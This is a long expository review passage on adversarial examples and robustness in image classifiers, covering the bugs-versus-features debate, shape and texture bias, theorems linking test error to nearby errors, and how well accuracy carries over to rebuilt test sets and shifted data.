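The paper drew so much debate that the online journal Distill invited other researchers to test it. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, two of the researchers who reproduced the relabelling result, had been sceptical at first. The remaining dispute was over how much the result explains.

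Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes to images that fooled a separate target network but that the ten still classified correctly. Reversing a generally useful feature would fool the ten as well, so the search had to find quirks of the target. It succeeded in 98.6% of attempts. The resulting examples fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from the standard search.

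He then reran the shifted-label experiment with these pictures. The new network gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned only from the visible animals. With the standard search under the usual allowance of 8 steps, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The 23.7% rate for true labels confirms that the standard search picks up useful features. But the network still relied on the visible content more often than on the invisible patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Which kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on details such as the shape and size of the allowed change.

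Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data with no fragile features. His pictures were entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

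Wallace (2019) also challenged the relabelling result, showing in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that perturbations are not needed. He trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1% of test pictures correctly, and had it label the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. He concluded that the labels contain information about the first network, and that the second partly copies it.

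Wallace's result weakens the impression that adversarial perturbations are special. It does less damage to the claim about features, because copying the first network helps only if the patterns it relies on are useful on real pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that labels a horse on grass "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs. The next network can still learn from this wrong label that green backgrounds and frogs go together in the dataset. They also note that Nakkiran's pictures are labeled with a network's wrong answers, as Wallace's are, but a network trained on Nakkiran's learns almost nothing about the true classes.

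In the same reply, they accepted that some adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning flaws in a particular network. They claimed that removing every such flaw would still leave networks vulnerable, because the useful fragile features would remain in the data.

### Separating bugs from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it does not work by adding or removing features of the data. To measure this, they trained four extra copies of the attacked network in the same way, from different random starting points. They then compared how far an alteration moves the copies' average output with how far apart that output normally is for pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had really changed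 class, while a value near 0 means the alteration affects only the attacked network.

They checked the distinction with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after such a transformation. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The bugs are narrow flaws that these small changes usually undo, while ordinary adversarial examples survive them about as reliably as a real feature should.

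The mix depends on how much the attacker may change the image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 on the measure when each colour value could move by one step out of 255. This fell to 39.6% at three steps and 0.2% at the usual eight. The near-zero robust accuracy of ordinary networks in the standard test is therefore mostly due to useful features. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure suits networks whose copies end up behaving alike.

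The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its internal weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the change needed to reverse the network's features stayed at an average overall size of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

Crawford and colleagues then replicated the training on robustified data. Their network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% under the usual allowance, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks used non-robust features, which the robustified pictures were supposed to lack. Bugs could also have explained the gap, since nothing in robustified pictures protects against them, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1.

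Their explanation is that a robust feature often consists of smaller, fragile ones. The robust network responds to the whole feature, but an ordinary network trained on the same pictures can pick out its parts. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had proposed something similar in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, giving a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as examples of small parts that predict the class. They trained networks on shifted-label pictures and tested them on robustified ones. These networks scored 22% to 24% on the nine-class ImageNet subset, about twice the rate of guessing, even though they were supposed to have learned only non-robust features and the test pictures were supposed to contain only robust ones.

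That inference is weaker if robustified pictures also contain independent non-robust features. But if the entanglement is real, a feature people can't see may still be related to the concept. For example, a network that relies on a faint trace of whiskers is using a real detail of cats in a form that is very easy to disturb.

### Shape and texture

Other experiments look at cues that people can see. Geirhos and colleagues popularised the claim that image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, while people go mainly by shape. Their test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the set as 1,280 images from 16 broad classes, made with software that repaints one picture in the style of another. The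 usual score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Standard networks such as ResNet-50, a widely used 2015 design, classify by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a version of ImageNet without its texture information, the networks handled some kinds of corrupted images better.

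Newer models rely less on texture. Vision transformers are a later design that can directly relate distant parts of a picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that these models have a lower texture bias, and that models trained on pictures together with text use shape more as humans do. Training matters as well as design, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training regime modelled on how human vision develops.

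The shape-bias score is an unreliable measure of these differences. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. In their tests, standard networks that could choose from all their training classes identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither cue. The images also spread the texture over the background, so it covers more area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the background texture from the test images, with no change to the networks, raised ordinary networks' scores as much as training on repainted pictures did.

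Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time instead of forcing a choice between cues. They used photographs from 16 categories and measured how much of their original accuracy 20 people and a range of networks kept. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80% when the texture was smoothed away. When each picture was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, the ResNet-50 kept 28% and people kept 76%. On this evidence, the ResNet-50 depended much more on local shape than on texture.

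The same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures after training with a modern recipe, compared with 28% after different training, so the training procedure substantially affects which cues a network depends on. The newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. A ResNet-50 had labelled most of the photographs with high confidence, and harder pictures might give a different profile.

### How much a trained model relies on such features

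The relabelling experiments show that accuracy rewards any predictive pattern, visible or not, but they are a poor guide to how much a particular deployed model relies on invisible ones. The network that scored 43.7% was trained on a dataset built to make visible features misleading, and nobody would deploy it. A normally trained network's score of 95.3% also doesn't show what mixture of robust and non-robust features it uses.

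Estimating the mixture requires tests on the trained model. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 images that the adversarially trained one got wrong, and the reverse was true of 2,140 images. The difference of 2,862 images is the ordinary network's 5.7-percentage-point lead in accuracy.

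Filtering out the finest detail from the 5,002 images cut the ordinary network's accuracy on them from 100% to 23.7%. With a milder filter, it still correctly labelled 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally labelled correctly. Fine detail evidently supplied much of the ordinary network's advantage. It also caused some errors, since with the milder filter the network correctly labelled 31.8% of the 2,140 images it had originally got wrong.

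Any disturbance would probably produce part of both shifts, because Zhang and colleagues selected the images by which network happened to be right, and such images are likely to include many borderline cases. The size of the fragile group also depends on the comparison network. The images that only the ordinary network labels correctly make up 7.6% of the set when it is compared with a mildly robust ResNet-50, and 16.9% when the same ordinary network is compared with a strongly robust one.

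## Mathematical results on accuracy and nearby errors

The experiments above tested particular networks. A theorem can cover every classifier, but only by assuming something about the classifier or the data. Much of the disagreement over the results below is about whether real images fit those assumptions.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked the errors a classifier makes on noisy copies of a picture to the distance of its nearest error. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. Now add Gaussian noise of scale s, which moves every pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part also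 has standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. If a share m of the noisy copies get the wrong label, then:

distance to the boundary = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which also appears in the guarantee for randomised smoothing.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with s = 0.1 appears as clearly visible grain. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original picture. The noise has a typical length of s√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and about 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. The noisy copies of that photograph are therefore about 167 times farther from it than the nearest error is, yet the classifier labels 99% of them correctly. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of length 0.23 moves each value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of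 the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The boundary would be 0.5 away if 1 noisy copy in 3.5 million got the wrong label, and 1 away if about 1 in 10^23 did. Random noise is a poor way to find the worst version of a picture, but with this formula, even a small error rate in a noise test gives an estimate of the distance.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far off the formula is. For pictures from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, they found the noise scale that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, noise of scale 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" on 0.1% of noisy copies. The formula predicts that the nearest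 poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error with another label, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024, so a prediction for one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

The key assumption, flatness, held roughly for the study's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It failed for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

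A related result holds for any classifier. If a share m of the noisy copies are errors, and m is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region of given probability grows when its edge moves outwards. A region with a flat edge grows slowest, so a flat boundary is the best case. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies and doesn't establish how close the clean picture is to an error.

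### Adversarial examples as ordinary test error

On this reading, adversarial examples lie in the same region of errors that random noise occasionally lands in, and a deliberate search finds the nearest edge of that region. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through image space and found that the errors from noise and from the search lay in one connected region. They also re-tested several published defences that had only masked the gradient. None improved accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed them.

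John_Maxwell (2019) took the idea further in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If one model is 99% accurate and another, with unrelated errors, is 99.9% accurate, the first is wrong in about 10 of every 11 cases where they disagree. Anyone with the better model can find the other's errors by looking for disagreements, and the only complete defence is perfect accuracy. A commenter objected that such errors need not be close to correctly classified inputs. For example, a cat detector that labels close-ups of the sun as cats has a flaw, but no small change turns a photograph of a cat or a dog into a close-up of the sun. John_Maxwell replied that he counted any input chosen to cause an error as an adversarial example.

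The objection is right about the narrower meaning used here. Test error implies that errors exist somewhere, but proving that they are close to correctly classified pictures requires a further argument. For some artificial datasets, that argument follows from the geometry.

### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two spheres a random point came from. The spheres share a centre in 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors without leaving the sphere, so that the correct label could not change, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000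 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

They proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any model with a small but fixed error rate. If a model labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of:

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

With 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, this limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10, and with 150,528 dimensions it is 0.006. It is so small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are clustered around one pole, they cover 1% of the surface, and a region that large has to extend nearly to the equator, where most of the other points are. The trained networks came close to this limit despite very different designs.

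One of the networks was simple enough to inspect. The correct rule is to add up the squares of the 500 coordinates and compare the total with a threshold. This network used coordinates along its own axes and multiplied each square by a learned weight, so it could be perfect only if every weight lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because weights that were too high and too low cancelled out on a typical point. Searching for points where they do not cancel can reveal errors. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned a perfect rule, and the nearby errors disappeared.

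The theorem assumes that the examples are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST by constructing an artificial error region that contained 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times further away than the network's were.

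Later measurements on photographs agree. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate from samples how robust an imperfect classifier could be if the spread of the pictures were the only limit. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans raised the estimate for CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%, under the usual limit on changes to each picture. The most robust CIFAR-10 model so far reaches 75.28%, so the spread of the pictures doesn't explain most of its failures. Prescott and colleagues did not produce a classifier that reaches 93%, and their calculation ignores which pictures belong to which class. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that finding the real limit requires the labels.

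The idea that nearby errors follow from ordinary error therefore holds up better for errors in noise than for errors on clean test pictures. A 1% error rate in heavy noise suggests an error nearby if the boundary is roughly flat, but the same rate on the ordinary test set does not mean there must be one, at least for the digits and photographs in these studies.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

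A different kind of theorem concerns the accuracy a classifier loses when it becomes robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines a dataset with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The strong and weak features are concrete versions of the robust and non-robust features in the previous section.

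With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is correct 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature if p = 0.95.

An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. This puts their average three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is barely affected, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

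The theorem extends this to every possible classifier, including ones that combine the features in complicated ways:

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × test error

When p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% test accuracy (1% test error) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The same numbers illustrate the proof. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features indicate the right class. A classifier with only 1% error can agree with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, the same pattern of disagreement appears in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier's input looks the same in both situations, so it again agrees with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which makes it right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all examples. Contradicting both kinds of feature would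 not help, because it loses more accuracy on ordinary examples than it gains on attacked ones.

The limit on accuracy under attack rises quickly as test accuracy falls. It is 76% at a test accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a test accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features have slightly larger means, a standard linear method scores above 99% on ordinary examples and below 1% on attacked ones. With adversarial training, the method uses only the strong feature and scores p on both. More data would not remove this conflict between test accuracy and robustness, because even the most accurate classifier possible for the dataset is vulnerable to attack.

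The theorem depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong and on the adversary being able to reverse every other feature. There is some sign of this in real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain strength. This shows which features the classifiers used, but not whether photographs contain reliable features good enough for near-perfect accuracy. People can read the altered pictures, which is a reason to think such features may exist.

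### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single pixel value. For every picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, converted to steps on the 0-to-255 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is the nine-class subset from the previous section.

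| Dataset | Usual allowed change (steps) | Smallest distance within the training set (steps) | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 steps in at least one colour value, while the usual attack changes each value by only 8. The researchers had to exclude a few examples from the last two datasets, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures.

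If every picture in one class is at least 2r from every picture in the others, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and also robust to any change up to r. After a change of at most r, a picture of a frog is still within r of a frog and at least r from the other classes, so the right label can at worst tie. The value of r would be about 27 steps for CIFAR-10 and about 94 steps for MNIST. The MNIST value is 0.37 of the pixel range, slightly less than the 0.4 within which Tramèr and colleagues turned one digit into another.

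The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its normal distributions are unbounded, so examples from opposite classes can be arbitrarily close. The theorem also applies only when the allowed change is at least as large as the distance between the two means of a weak feature, whereas the usual changes to photographs are much smaller than the distances in the table. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness do not intrinsically conflict in image classification.

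That evidence is persuasive for the published test sets, where an accurate and robust labelling exists, but weaker for all the pictures a classifier might be given. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible picture of a frog, and pictures of a frog and a toad that nobody has photographed may be closer together than any pair from different classes in CIFAR-10. Any two photographs are also likely to differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, whatever they show. As a check, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and found that the true classes were further apart than the random ones.

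They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the test pictures included, and it reached 100% test accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. Training on the test pictures makes these scores invalid as a test, but they show that an ordinary network design can represent a classifier this accurate and robust. The difficulty is in generalising to new pictures. An adversarially trained network in the same study had 99.84% accuracy on its training pictures and 83.51% on test pictures. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training pictures and 43.51% on test pictures.

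Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. On this evidence, the measured loss of accuracy from robust training has more to do with training methods and limited data than with an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues allowed for this in the original paper, noting that models might rely on brittle features even where a perfect, robust classifier exists.

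Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a gap between the classes. They compared the most accurate boundary between two classes with the boundary that is best under attack, allowing the classifier to have any shape. If an attack can change an input by up to ε, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth. Robustness therefore moves the boundary only slightly when ε is small. This fits Nakkiran's earlier suggestion, which they discuss, that accuracy suffers because the classifiers are too simple.

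The proof assumes that the balance between the two classes shifts steadily across the boundary. The version for finite data also assumes that both classes can occur everywhere in the region under study, which is the opposite of the clean separation in the table and a poor description of photographs. It also requires at least (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples in d dimensions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and the usual ε, that is more than 10^6,900 images. The result is good evidence that no general law makes robust classifiers inaccurate, but it is little help with a training set of 50,000 images, such as CIFAR-10's.

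### Convolutional networks with random weights

The remaining theorem assumes almost nothing about the pictures but a lot about the network. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers that applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. They proved that if a two-class network has random weights, then for any given input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For a typical input, the length of the step is proportional to the length of the input divided by √n, where n is the number of input values (√n is 388 for 150,528 values). No method could succeed with a much smaller change, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of about this relative size.

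With high probability, the network's output is at most a in size, and its slope at the input is at least C. The slope also changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving the input downhill by that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative.

The proof requires a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function (the operation each layer applies to its sums), which excludes the popular ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already covered random ReLU networks of any width, but with larger input changes and no efficient way to find them. The new proof's constants are also very loose. For five layers and an activation with a slope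 of 1, it guarantees an overall slope of only about 0.00001, so it gives no useful distance for a network of realistic size.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the weights are random. "Most" in the title refers to networks with randomly drawn weights, as they are before training starts. The theorem therefore suggests that fragility can be present before a network has learned any feature of the data. It does not imply that training must preserve this fragility, and adversarial training removes a good part of it.

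## Fresh test sets and changed conditions

The results so far do not show how well a test score predicts performance on new, unaltered photographs. Researchers have checked this directly by collecting new photographs and running existing models on them, and these tests have produced the strongest evidence that test accuracy is informative.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. When developers keep a model because it does well on 10,000 particular pictures, part of its score may be specific to those pictures, a problem called adaptive overfitting. To test for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

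CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection, Tiny Images, whose finer labels helped the team match the original mix of pictures within each class. Two of the researchers did the job of the original student labellers, and the team kept 2,000 new pictures. For ImageNet, the team gathered Flickr photographs from about the same years as the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select those containing a named object. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

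| Test set and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

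Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error on test sets of this size is about one point either way, so chance cannot explain the drops.

The ranking hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

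Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, progress on the old test would have stalled on the new one. The newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results on the same pictures to build on. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

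Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner check. It divides each test set, usually at random, into a public part, on which entrants see their scores during the competition, and a private part that determines the final ranking. Both parts normally come from the same source, so a gap between the two scores suggests overfitting rather than harder examples. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the scores in 120 competitions, some with more than 20,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point. Most exceptions had very small test sets or a split that was not random.

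Similarity between models may be part of the reason. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. Trying a thousand near-copies of a model gives far fewer chances of a lucky score than trying a thousand unrelated models.

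### Why the new ImageNet pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues also built two easier ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. On the main set, where an average of 73% of workers had selected each picture, models scored 11.8 points below their original accuracy. They scored 3.2 points below it on the set with an 85% average, and 2.1 points above it on the set with a 93% average. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, as much as it differs among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

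The 73% figure was puzzling because the workers had selected the original ImageNet pictures slightly less often, at 71%, so the new pictures should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise in the workers' votes had hidden a real difference. Only about ten workers had judged each picture. Suppose that eight of the ten select a photograph from the raw Flickr pool. Many pictures in that pool are poor examples of their label, so this is probably a weaker picture that got a high vote by chance. An ImageNet photograph with the same vote is probably as good as the vote suggests, or better, because ImageNet's makers had already removed the poor examples. Matching pictures by their votes therefore selects new pictures that are worse than the old ones.

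Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge whether each picture matched its label. On average, 85.2% said yes for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Most of the ImageNet drop therefore reflects less clear-cut pictures rather than a failure on equivalent ones. A 4.5-point drop in how often people select the pictures still lowers a classifier's accuracy by about 8 points, which is a sign of brittleness. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that the new pictures hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models, so resistance to tiny computed changes gave it no advantage on new photographs.

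### Accuracy on the line

The new test sets are mild examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it later meets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether the same regularity holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and measured the accuracy of each on ordinary test data and on shifted data. They then converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function used above, and fitted a straight line:

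Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.4, a model at 95% falls to 89% and a model at 80% falls to 67%. The better model loses fewer points, although both shift by the same amount on the converted scale. The smaller losses of the best models in Recht and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to the percentage scale.

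The table gives R², the share of the variation in converted shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Changed condition | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after ImageNet training | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
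| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. A developer choosing a model for new satellite images can therefore do well by picking the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. But the line has to be measured for each shift, and ordinary accuracy alone does not show how far performance will fall. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the fall without labelling new data, by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which tends to follow a similar line.

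Gains on ImageNet also carry over to other image tasks. Recht and colleagues cite experiments by Kornblith's group, who retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets and found that accuracy on those datasets usually rose with ImageNet accuracy, roughly linearly. Miller and colleagues found that training on ImageNet first improved accuracy on both the satellite and wildlife tasks, under ordinary and shifted conditions.

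Miller and colleagues proved that a line of this kind appears in a simple artificial case. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance of each cloud's centre from the origin by α and the clouds' spread σ by γ, then moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line. For a linear classifier trained without any information about that random line, the relationship is:

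Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With d = 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, the error is at most about 0.004 with 95% probability. Almost none of the movement is in the direction that affects the classifier's answer, as with random noise.

Someone who knows the classifier can move the centres in that direction, and the line then no longer holds. This fits the fact that models with similar test accuracy differ widely in robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy predicts performance well under shifts that arise independently of the model, but poorly under changes chosen to defeat the model.

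### Where the line breaks

Some shifts that weren't designed to fool a model also break the pattern. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue images from a new hospital. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pixel correlations as real pictures. Their theory predicts this, because the linear relationship depends on the shift preserving the overall shape of the data.

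Training on other data can move a model to a different line relating accuracy on the old test set to accuracy on the new one. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets than models trained on it. After they were also trained on CIFAR-10, they fell on the usual line.

Wrong training labels can reverse the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, coloured MNIST digits so that the colour partly predicted whether a digit was below 5, and gave some of the digits wrong labels. They trained networks until they fitted every training label, then tested them on digits where colour was a less reliable predictor. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better on these digits when few training labels were wrong, but worse when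 many were.

The same thing happened with more than 400 models trained on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. The relationship was negative when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted every label. It was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label.

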